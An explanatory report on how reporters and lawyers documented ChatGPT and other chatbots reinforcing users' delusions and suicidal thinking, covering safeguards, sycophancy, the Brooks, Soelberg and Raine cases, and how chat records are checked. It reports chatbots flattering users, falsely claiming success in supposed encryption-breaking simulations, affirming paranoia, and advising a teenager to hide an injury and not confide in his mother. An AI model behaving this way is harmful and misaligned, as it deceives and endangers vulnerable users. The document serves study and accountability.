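# How journalists and litigants documented chatbots reinforcing delusions and suicidal thinking

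## How chatbots, their safeguards and their safety reports work

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is a chatbot, a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. From 2025, reporters and bereaved families published long records of conversations in which ChatGPT and other chatbots affirmed users' delusions or their thoughts of suicide. In many of these cases the problem developed over weeks or months. OpenAI tests its models and publishes the results in safety reports, but those reports had not shown this failure, and the public learned of it from newspapers and court filings. OpenAI first acknowledged in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The way chatbots, safeguards and tests work partly explains why OpenAI's safety reports did not include a problem that relatives later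 found by reading conversations on a phone.

### Turns, sessions and memory

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the possible next words or parts of words from all the text it has: the developer's hidden instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier replies, and what it has written so far of the current reply. A user message and the chatbot's reply make up one turn. At each new turn, the software passes the whole conversation to the model again.

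Chatting does not normally alter the model, so a chatbot that seems to have come to accept a user's theory after three weeks is usually running the same model as on the first day. But the text the model continues has changed, and by then it may include many pages of the chatbot agreeing with the user.

The context window is the text, including earlier messages, that a model can take into account when it writes a reply. When a conversation exceeds the window's maximum size, the software has to drop or condense some of the text, often the oldest part, so a remark from early in the conversation may no longer reach the model.

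A session is one conversation, from the opening of a chat to its end. When a newspaper describes "a months-long conversation", it may mean hundreds of sessions or a single session that the user returned to every night. A new session starts without the earlier turns unless the product has a memory, a feature that carries information about a user from one session into later ones. Typically the software stores notes or retrieves old passages and adds them to the new context window. Memory can carry over details such as a dog's name or a theory of the universe but leave out a message that would have worried a human reader. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make its safeguards work across conversations, so that someone who had expressed suicidal intent in one chat would get a suitable reply in the next.

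*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,000 per person. These people are the kind of user whose records reached the press, but they are not typical of users overall.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful replies. OpenAI's August 2025 post is a convenient guide to what ChatGPT had at the time.

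The first safeguard is training. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and point users toward help. Because this safeguard is part of the model itself, it is probabilistic. Training makes the right reply much more likely in the situations it covered but does not guarantee it in others.

A classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot's model, that sorts messages into categories such as self-harm content, usually by giving each a score. If a reply scores above a chosen threshold, the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous replies but also blocks harmless ones, such as answers to a nurse asking about warning signs or a novelist writing a funeral scene. OpenAI conceded that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

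The model is trained to refer users who express suicidal intent to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, or an online directory of helplines elsewhere. ChatGPT also suggested a break during very long sessions.

OpenAI said that if it detected a user who was planning to harm other people, a small team read the conversation and could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The post describes no comparable human review for those cases, so by OpenAI's description a user who was a danger only to themselves depended on the model's reply, the classifier and the helpline number.

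These layers of safeguards were poorly suited to delusions because the early work had concentrated on acute self-harm. OpenAI gave the example of a user who says enthusiastically that they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown them that they are invincible. The user isn't asking for forbidden information. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might take the statement as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

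### How approval becomes agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Much of it seems to come from a standard stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and engineers use the ratings to adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were correct. A model trained on such ratings learns to agree with users.

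The same paper gathers several attempts to measure the result. In SycEval, a set of mathematics and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to match the user's mistaken belief in 14.66% of cases. In SYCON-Bench, where a simulated user keeps pressing a point, models typically gave way within a few turns, and the training meant to align them with human preferences made this worse. Neither benchmark tests delusions, and a model that gives up a correct answer in mathematics may still challenge a user who claims to be a prophet. The benchmarks do establish that the tendency is general, and Au Yeung and colleagues find it in models from several companies.

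Sycophancy is also easy to confuse with kindness, which the safeguards require. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, compare the chatbot with a therapist who treats psychosis. The therapist takes the patient's distress seriously and gently tests the belief behind it without losing the patient's trust. A chatbot that takes the distress seriously but doesn't test the belief will sound caring while strengthening the belief.

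### Delusions, suicidal ideation and "AI psychosis"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, adds that the beliefs are not normal in the person's culture. Nielsen and Osler (2026) object in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that such definitions do not separate delusions well from religious experience, superstition and conspiratorial thinking. Telling them apart is even harder from a chat log, which records what a person typed but may not show anyone presenting them with contrary evidence.

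Suicidal ideation means thinking about or planning suicide. It ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a detailed plan, and does not by itself imply an attempt. Figures for "planning or intent" therefore exclude its milder forms.

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up the user's confidence in a false belief. The term describes a conversation and is not a medical diagnosis. In *Chatbots and delusions*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard sketches how one might develop. A user prone to psychosis offers a slightly odd idea, the chatbot confirms it, the user returns with a somewhat odder one, and so on. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes a research framework that adds two factors to sycophancy, namely that the chatbot mirrors the user's language and produces highly personal content. A related term, emotional reliance, means attachment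 to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It can occur without any false belief.

The popular name for this phenomenon is "AI psychosis". In 2023 Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, raised the possibility that chatbots might trigger or maintain delusions in people prone to psychosis, and he has since written that this was speculation at the time. The term itself seems to have come from the internet and the press two years later, though it is unclear who first wrote it. Some accounts credit Østergaard, but his question was about delusions. In spring 2025 a Reddit thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis" was gathering stories from users' relatives, according to DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025). By 5 August, Hart's explainer for Time magazine, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (2025),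 described "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" as colloquial names already in use. In September O'Toole pointed out the new term to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (2025).

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, and many psychiatrists dislike the term. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart that it may be a misnomer because the cases involve mostly delusions, while psychosis usually means a wider cluster of symptoms, such as hallucinations and disordered thinking. But according to Hudon and Stip's summary of the current DSM, one core symptom can be enough, and delusions are a core symptom.

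The more serious complaint is that the term is too broad. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early study that simulated such conversations, used "AI psychosis" for any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. Nielsen and Osler reply that this definition would include a patient with an anxiety disorder who starts to sleep worse, though such a patient has not lost touch with reality. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, makes a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). He and his co-authors distinguish cases by the chatbot's role: it may set off symptoms in someone with no history of them, worsen an existing illness, help to develop a story that leads to risky acts, or be what the delusion is about. Using one label for all of these obscures what the chatbot contributed,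 which is what matters most to a court or a doctor.

Au Yeung and colleagues think a recognized label could prompt clinicians to ask about chatbot use and help researchers count cases, though they also stop short of calling it an established disorder. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which is safer when the only evidence is a transcript because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open.

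### System cards and two ways of testing

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the developer's tests of the model and their results. In a typical test, staff give the model a set of prompts on a sensitive subject. A person or another model grades each reply against a written rule, and the card gives the share that passed.

A single-turn test scores a chatbot's reply to one message with no earlier conversation, while a multi-turn test scores its replies within a longer conversation.

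In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his tomato plants seem to grow faster when he plays the cello to them, and asks what it thinks. The chatbot calls this a charming idea, mentions that light and water matter too, and suggests that he measure the plants for a few weeks. This reply would rightly pass a single-turn test. But the same message and reply could come at turn 80, after the man has reported three months of measurements that show no difference, stopped seeing his friends so that he can play for six hours a day, and talked of giving up his job. A grader who saw the whole conversation would fail the reply, because it ignores his results and encourages him to keep playing.

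Single-turn tests are cheap, easy to repeat, and good for comparing models. A multi-turn test needs someone to write or simulate the user's messages, each of which should depend on the chatbot's last reply. The number of turns matters to readers of a system card, because a ten-turn test reveals little about how a chatbot behaves at turn 400. A test confined to one session also cannot show how memory affects the chatbot's behavior over six months.

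### From the first reports to the state lawsuits

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is limited to the plaintiffs' allegations and the chat passages their lawyers selected. More information may come out in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In California, one judge can handle similar lawsuits from several counties in a coordination proceeding.

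- May 2025: Relatives describe users' spiritual delusions on Reddit and in Rolling Stone. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, logs the reports in *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025).
- June 2025: The New York Times profiles people who came to believe that ChatGPT was channeling spirits or had become sentient.
- Early August 2025: OpenAI admits that its model at times "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", as Hart reported.
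- Late August 2025: OpenAI publishes its account of its safeguards. The same month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue the company over his death, a claim it contests.
- October 2025: OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- November 2025: Two legal organizations file seven further lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that include delusions and suicide.
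- December 2025: Forty-two state attorneys general write to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".
- March 2026: Moore and colleagues publish their analysis of the 19 users' logs.
- June 2026: Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).
- 14 October 2026: Eight more states sue under consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people toward suicide; OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

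## How reporters obtained and checked the conversations

Reporters had been reading users' chats for well over a year when the states sued. This work is like other reporting from documents, except that a chat record can run to thousands of pages and most of the words come from a program that makes false statements, including about itself.

### Finding a case

Some of the first users to contact the press did so because ChatGPT had told them to. In May 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation, and soon believed that he was trapped in a false universe. When he accused it of lying, ChatGPT produced a confession and told him to alert OpenAI and the media, including the reporter Kashmir Hill. Hill told his story in The New York Times in June 2025, under the headline *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them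 Spiraling*, and added that the paper's technology reporters had received quite a few such messages. Finding cases this way favors people who think they have uncovered a secret the world must hear, because people with other delusions, such as that their neighbors are listening to them, may not write to a newspaper.

Other cases came through relatives and Reddit. A farmer told a friend who works in AI that his wife had come to see an entity she reached through ChatGPT as her true partner. The friend posted about it and received many similar stories, including one from Kent Taylor, whose son Alexander had died in an encounter with police. Relatives were also the sources for Miles Klee's May report in Rolling Stone. In June the technology site Futurism described transcripts in which ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him.

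The Wall Street Journal obtained conversations without relying on anyone to come forward. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler collected ChatGPT logs that search engines had indexed, and in early August reported a pattern of the chatbot reinforcing beliefs about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries. Such logs show that the behavior recurs among unconnected users, but they seldom reveal who the users were or what happened to them afterward. Clinicians are more likely to know this. Blum's *AI psychosis* recounts that Rebecca Ruiz of Mashable interviewed mental health experts, including one who had hospitalized a dozen people that year. But clinicians owe their patients confidentiality and can't simply hand over a chat.

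Allan Brooks, whose case became the best documented of 2025, posted a comment on Reddit after his delusion ended. Hill and Dylan Freedman saw the comment and contacted him.

### Getting the whole file and checking it

Brooks, then 47, was a corporate recruiter living near Toronto. Hill and Freedman asked him for his entire ChatGPT history while reporting *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, published in The New York Times in August 2025, and received a full export. They analyzed the part that began on May 6, which covered 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, in more than 5,000 exchanges and 3,000 pages. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, an average of roughly 18 and 200 words per exchange.

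Because Hill and Freedman had the full record, they could report that Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it had reassured him each time. A folder of screenshots would not have shown how many requests were missing. The older conversations also showed how he ordinarily used ChatGPT. He had asked for recipes and advice about his divorce, and once asked whether his small dog would survive eating a shepherd's pie.

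The reporters read hundreds of pages, though not all of them. They used AI systems to search the text by theme and summarize each day, and wrote code to check the statistics. This was a sensible way to handle a million words, but an AI summary can miss a reply in which the chatbot objected. Any claim that something never happened therefore also needs a direct search of the text.

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can change the text of a web page in a browser before taking the picture, or tell a chatbot to answer the next message with a given sentence and then crop out the instruction. A sharing link is harder to fake because the text sits on the company's servers, but the user chooses what to share. An export, which the account holder requests from the company, contains the account's conversations and the times of the messages, but it omits deleted chats and is an ordinary file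 that someone could edit.

The simplest check is to have the user open the account in front of the reporter and find several passages that the reporter has picked from the file. The user can also open the settings and show the saved memories and any custom instructions, which a user writes once and the software adds to each conversation. The reporter can also compare the dates of the conversations with records outside the account. In Brooks's case, these included screenshots he had texted to a friend, emails and LinkedIn messages to security officials, a subscription he bought in the first week, and a complaint to OpenAI's customer support.

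The published note on method describes how Hill and Freedman analyzed the file but mentions no test for tampering. The dates are consistent, though. The story opens on a Tuesday, as May 6, 2025 was, and 21 days later was the end of May, when Brooks told ChatGPT that it had made a fool of him. Hill and Freedman also sent parts of the transcript to OpenAI, which has its own records, and the company's published reply doesn't dispute the exchanges. An OpenAI support agent had earlier written to Brooks of "a critical failure in the safeguards", but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the agent was responding to Brooks's description of the situation and may never have looked at the log.

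### How Brooks's belief grew and ended

The conversation started after Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorizing 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi simply. The discussion moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks remarked that current methods of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for The New York Times, identified this as the point where the replies changed from fairly plain and accurate to flattering.

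By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about mathematics and time revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci, but it did not address the mathematics.

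Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. The chatbot named the theory Chronoarithmics. According to the theory, numbers are not static and can "emerge" over time, and the chatbot suggested uses in logistics, astronomy and cryptography. When Brooks wanted proof, it ran what it described as simulations, including an attempt to break the encryption that protects global payments. It began by writing real programs, made little headway, and then falsely reported success.

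Brooks felt that the supposed success gave him a duty to warn people. He sent messages that Lawrence had drafted to security professionals and to government bodies, including the US National Security Agency. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a federal agency who asked for proof. Lawrence told Brooks that everyone else was silent because the findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. The chatbot had turned what an outsider would have seen as evidence against the theory into evidence for it. By then Brooks was skipping meals and sleeping little, while Lawrence proposed a levitation machine and generated a picture of a force-field vest.

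Late in May Brooks asked again whether the project could be a hallucination, and Lawrence insisted that the work was sound. Brooks then described the project to Google's Gemini, the chatbot he used at work, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. It acknowledged his distress, suggested professional help and gave him a crisis line only after he wrote that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse".

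To test whether Gemini was the safer product, Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. All three responded to Brooks's message that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day by confirming his breakthroughs and encouraging him to eat. Gemini had been skeptical when it received the entire story in one message, with no agreeable replies before it.

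The test was small. Each model received fewer than 20 messages from a record of more than 5,000 exchanges and wrote one reply. The reporters used the versions sold to software developers, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. Because the excerpts included ChatGPT's own replies, the test showed that other models would continue a delusional conversation, but not whether they would have started one from a question about pi.

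### Asking experts, friends and the company

Judging the Brooks transcript required more than one expert. The mathematician Terence Tao told The New York Times that the formulas and programs did not persuade him, because the text mixed the technical and looser meanings of the same words. Without an expert like Tao, a reporter could not have told a poor theory from an unconventional one, and neither could Brooks.

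The reporters printed two conflicting opinions of Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the conversation and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Both opinions could be right, because Vasan read what he had typed in May and the therapist met him after the belief had collapsed. Citing the case as a confirmed psychosis leaves out the therapist's opinion.

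Brooks's best friend, Louis, could confirm what Brooks had believed and when, because he had received the screenshots. He was less useful as a judge of the ideas because he had come to believe in them too. A reporter who talks to friends and family should ask what each of them thought at the time.

The full record also let the reporters test OpenAI's claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that when conversations go down a rabbit hole "we try to cut them off" or suggest another way of thinking. Vasan saw no sign of that in what she read. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was working on role play and model behavior generally, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research there, denied that it tuned ChatGPT to keep people chatting for hours. The article disclosed that the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright. For a later investigation of the company, The New York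 Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

### Working without the user: Stein-Erik Soelberg

On August 5, 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, discovered that Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, and himself. Julie Jargon of the Wall Street Journal followed up on a resident's tip, and she and Kessler found that Soelberg had posted long videos of himself scrolling through his chats with ChatGPT. Their article, *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), drew on nearly 23 hours of those videos, 72 pages of earlier police reports, other public records and interviews. The reporters disclosed that they did not have his entire chat log.

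The videos show Soelberg asking the chatbot, which he called Bobby, about his suspicion that people were watching and poisoning him. When he said that his mother and a friend of hers had put a drug in his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him. It said a receipt for Chinese food contained references to his mother and a demonic symbol. At his request, it wrote a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion near zero. He said in a video that he had wanted an objective third party's opinion.

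But Soelberg had chosen what to film, and he was documenting what he called an awakening. The Wall Street Journal wrote that ChatGPT agreed with him "at almost every turn", but this can describe only the turns he posted. An upload date shows only that a chat took place by then. The last of his statements that the article dates came about three weeks before the deaths, so what ChatGPT wrote to him in the final days remains unknown. The families have since sued, and the lawsuits may reveal the rest of the conversations.

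The reporters could also only partly determine Soelberg's memory settings. A screen capture appeared to show ChatGPT's saved notes, including a description of Bobby's clothes and smile, but the reporters could not tell whether Soelberg had also let ChatGPT draw on all his past conversations.

The police reports and interviews were more useful in this case than they could have been in Brooks's. They recorded drinking, suicide threats and disorderly behavior going back to 2018. A childhood friend recalled Soelberg claiming a "connection to the divine" in December 2024, months before the chats became increasingly delusional in May 2025. Soelberg was already trying out chatbots by December, so the friend's memory doesn't rule out an earlier influence, but it does make it hard to argue that the 2025 conversations created the illness. Records like these seldom appear in such stories. Chung, Bernier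 and Hudon, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles they coded for outcome and causal language, 34 relied mainly on chats or screenshots and one relied mainly on police or medical documents.

OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, they found that it had suggested emergency services while discussing his claim that someone had poisoned him. OpenAI's statement was accurate for those chats, but suggesting help for a poisoning is different from questioning whether it happened. Reporters who receive such a statement should ask the company for the exchange and its date.

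### The Human Line Project's cases

The most often quoted figure for the number of such cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson founded in Quebec in 2025 after a relative entered a psychiatric hospital. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that Brisson began by sending questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit, asking about their own experience or that of someone close to them. Ten replied in the first week, and six of those reported hospitalizations or deaths. Staff and volunteers have continued to search forums and send questions, such as whether the user has lost a job and whether the user thinks the AI is alive.

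Patriquin reported more than 240 cases in November 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives almost 300 and credits the number to Ellen Huet and Rachel Metz of Bloomberg Businessweek. Later figures are 350, which Brisson gave Futurism, and 414, which the website Audience Intelligence gave in its summary of a BBC investigation. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* gives about 400, but that figure counts members of the support group rather than cases.

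These are reports that people submitted, and journalists have examined only a fraction of them. Huet and Metz spoke to nearly twenty people over two months, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*. The total can rise because more people are being harmed, more have heard of the group, or its volunteers have searched harder, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. It is good evidence that Brooks and Torres were not isolated cases, but it can't be used to calculate how common such cases are.

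The project also connects people with reporters, lawyers and researchers. Brooks answered one of its questionnaires, became its first employee, and later sued OpenAI through lawyers the project had referred him to. Futurism reported that the project also supplied many of the chat logs used in academic studies. These connections don't discredit the cases, but the same person may appear in a news story, a lawsuit, a case count and a study. For example, NPR (2026) retold Brooks's story, including the dog, the shepherd's pie and the question about pi, but this was not a second case.

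### Common errors and how to spot them

Even genuine excerpts can mislead when read alone. In Hill's June article, Alexander Taylor's last exchange with ChatGPT ends with the chatbot telling him that he is not alone and offering crisis resources. Rolling Stone later also worked from his transcripts, and Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* quotes a reply from that investigation that includes "You should want blood." Read alone, the first passage suggests that the safeguard worked, and the second that there was none. A quoted reply is more likely to mislead when it appears without the user's preceding message, its date or any indication of the conversation's length.

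When a new session opens with a persona or private vocabulary that nothing in the transcript explains, it may come from hidden context, such as a custom instruction, a saved memory or a deleted chat. A reporter who hasn't checked the settings cannot say that the chatbot adopted the role unprompted. In Brooks's case, the origin of the persona is visible because the log includes the moment when he named the chatbot Lawrence.

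A transcript can also omit messages the user saw. The New York Times reported that Torres told ChatGPT a message urging him to get mental help had appeared and then "magically deleted". ChatGPT replied that this had been "the Pattern's hand". The transcript contains his description of the warning, but a search for the warning itself might find nothing.

Another mistake is to rely on a chatbot's account of itself, such as by quoting it to explain its motives. ChatGPT told Torres that it had set out to break him and had done the same to 12 other people. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought it was "still being sycophantic" by giving Torres the confession he now wanted. ChatGPT also falsely told Brooks that it could work while he slept.

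Accounts given afterwards can be unreliable, so important dates should come from documents. Torres himself estimated that he used the chatbot for up to 16 hours a day, and the claim that he had no relevant psychiatric history comes from him and his mother. Reporters can check the hours against timestamps and, with his consent, could check the history against medical records. Even professionals' accounts differ on small facts. Patriquin dates the Human Line Project's launch to March and Brooks's hiring to September, while Futurism dates the founding to the summer and The Hustle dates the hiring to October.

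Because the reported cases are self-selected, percentages calculated from them don't describe a wider population. The abstract of Chung and colleagues' review gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but the 61 are articles about only 36 separate cases, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, avoids double counting by filing four reports on Torres, Taylor and others under one incident.

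Articles can also claim more about causes than the evidence supports. Hill's June article opens with the claim that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that the article showed ChatGPT reinforcing Torres's delusions but offered no evidence that it had caused them. Hill does attribute the claim to Torres, but Gruber is right that a transcript can't establish the cause when it doesn't cover Torres's life before the conversations. Only 4 of the 71 articles reviewed by Chung and colleagues explicitly raised another explanation.

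Detailed coverage of a suicide can lead vulnerable readers to imitate it. Guidance for journalists, including the World Health Organization's, recommends leaving out the method, not giving a single cause, and printing sources of help. Chung and colleagues found crisis resources in 18 of the 71 articles. Chat logs make the advice harder to follow because the most newsworthy exchange may be the one in which the user asks about a method. The Wall Street Journal described Soelberg's injuries from an earlier suicide attempt, a detail that was unnecessary to its account of the chatbot. Reporters can say that a chatbot answered questions about a method, and how many times, without printing the questions or answers.

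## Raine v. OpenAI: how a chat record became a lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine found their son's conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices after his death. On August 26, 2025, they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which the law firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project wrote for them, is 39 pages long and quotes a small part of seven months of conversations. Its claims are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The case has since joined similar ones in a coordination proceeding.

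### From homework to April 2025

Adam Raine was a high school student in California who was thinking of becoming a doctor. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to study the state's rules for teenage drivers.

In late fall Raine asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, anxious and bored but not sad. His dog and his grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk further. The family's lawyers object that it didn't suggest a mental health professional. In December Raine wrote that when his anxiety got bad, he found it calming to know that he could end his life. As quoted, ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch", without referring him to anyone for help.

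Other replies referred him to help. The lawyers allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, but acknowledge that it sometimes added crisis resources. On March 10 he asked whether it would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". One night he said in several messages that he was going to kill himself. Each time, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. After he attempted suicide in late March, it warned him that he was in serious danger even though he felt fine, and suggested medical attention.

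The complaint describes four suicide attempts in about two weeks, the last on April 4. After the second, Raine sent ChatGPT a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT told him how to hide it. He wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered, "You're not invisible to me."

On March 27, after Raine described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This is probably the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because Raine had thought of a way for his family to step in and the chatbot discouraged it.

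In April, according to the lawyers, ChatGPT discussed Adam Raine's suicide plans in aesthetic terms, told him he did not owe his parents survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. Early on April 11 he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT answered a technical question about them and wrote that it knew what he was asking. He died within hours, aged 16, and his mother found him.

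The lawyers chose these passages, and their choices affect how ChatGPT's behavior appears. At one point the complaint replaces ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed note saying that it resisted at first and provided crisis resources. The original complaint cuts off the last reply after ChatGPT tells Raine that he is tired of being strong. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, quotes more of that reply, including a request to talk "before you lean into anything final". The lawyers present those words as an attempt to keep him engaged instead of directing him to help, but OpenAI could present them as an attempt to delay him from acting.

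The original complaint gives two dates for the exchange about whether Adam Raine owed his parents survival. The introduction places it five days before his death, while the detailed narrative places it on April 10, the day before he died. The chat log is the better source for the order of events.

### What the counts show

A jury can't read seven months of messages, so the lawyers also counted mentions of suicide. Raine made 213 and ChatGPT made 1,275, about six times as many.

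The figures show that suicide came up repeatedly and that ChatGPT did not avoid the subject, but not that ChatGPT raised it six times as often as Raine or encouraged suicide. A mention may be a warning, a refusal or the name of a suicide hotline, and one reply may contain several. ChatGPT also tends to write far more than its users. In Allan Brooks's log, it wrote about eleven words for each of his. If the ratio was similar in Raine's conversations, ChatGPT used the word "suicide" less often than he did, relative to how much each wrote. The complaint gives no word counts, so nobody can check this from the filing. The count for Raine can also miss expressions of intent, because a message such as "I'm going to do it" doesn't contain the word.

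The lawyers also write that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Fewer than half of these, 181, scored above 50% confidence, and 23 scored above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. This increase is good evidence that the conversations were getting darker, longer, or both, but the complaint omits the total number of messages, which is needed to tell which.

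A flag means that a classifier detected something, not that a person saw the message, since the human review OpenAI described in August 2025 was for threats to others. It is also unclear whether the classifier flagged Raine's messages while he was alive. The lawyers say in the complaint that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis in real time, but they do not explain how they got the scores. They refer to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it after Raine's death. In that case the scores show what the classifier could detect, and only discovery can show what it did detect at the time.

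According to the complaint, the same classifier gave Raine's final photograph a self-harm score of 0%. That score supports the family's argument that the safeguard was poor but weakens their argument that OpenAI knew of the danger that night.

The lawyers say that Raine was using ChatGPT 3.7 hours a day by March 2025 and that 67% of his conversations touched on mental health, but they don't explain how they classified the conversations. According to the original complaint, Raine and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. According to the amended complaint, he sent more than 300 in a day. These figures are compatible because the larger one includes ChatGPT's replies.

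*News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, reports that 1.6% of his "chats" contained self-harm language in January, 11% in March and 17% in April, when he was sending 300 a day. Taken literally, the April figures mean about 50 such messages a day, or more than 500 before he died on the 11th, but the complaint counts only 377 flagged messages in the whole record. Either he sent 300 a day only on his busiest days, or the lawyers defined self-harm language more broadly than the classifier did. Neither document explains the discrepancy, so the two sets of figures should not go into one chart.

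### What the family has to prove

The complaint makes seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each brought under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and again under negligence, which does. For all four, the family must show that the defect or the company's failure was a substantial factor in the death, meaning more than a trivial cause but not necessarily the only one.

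To prove a design defect, the family must show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective when it reached Raine, and that he used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

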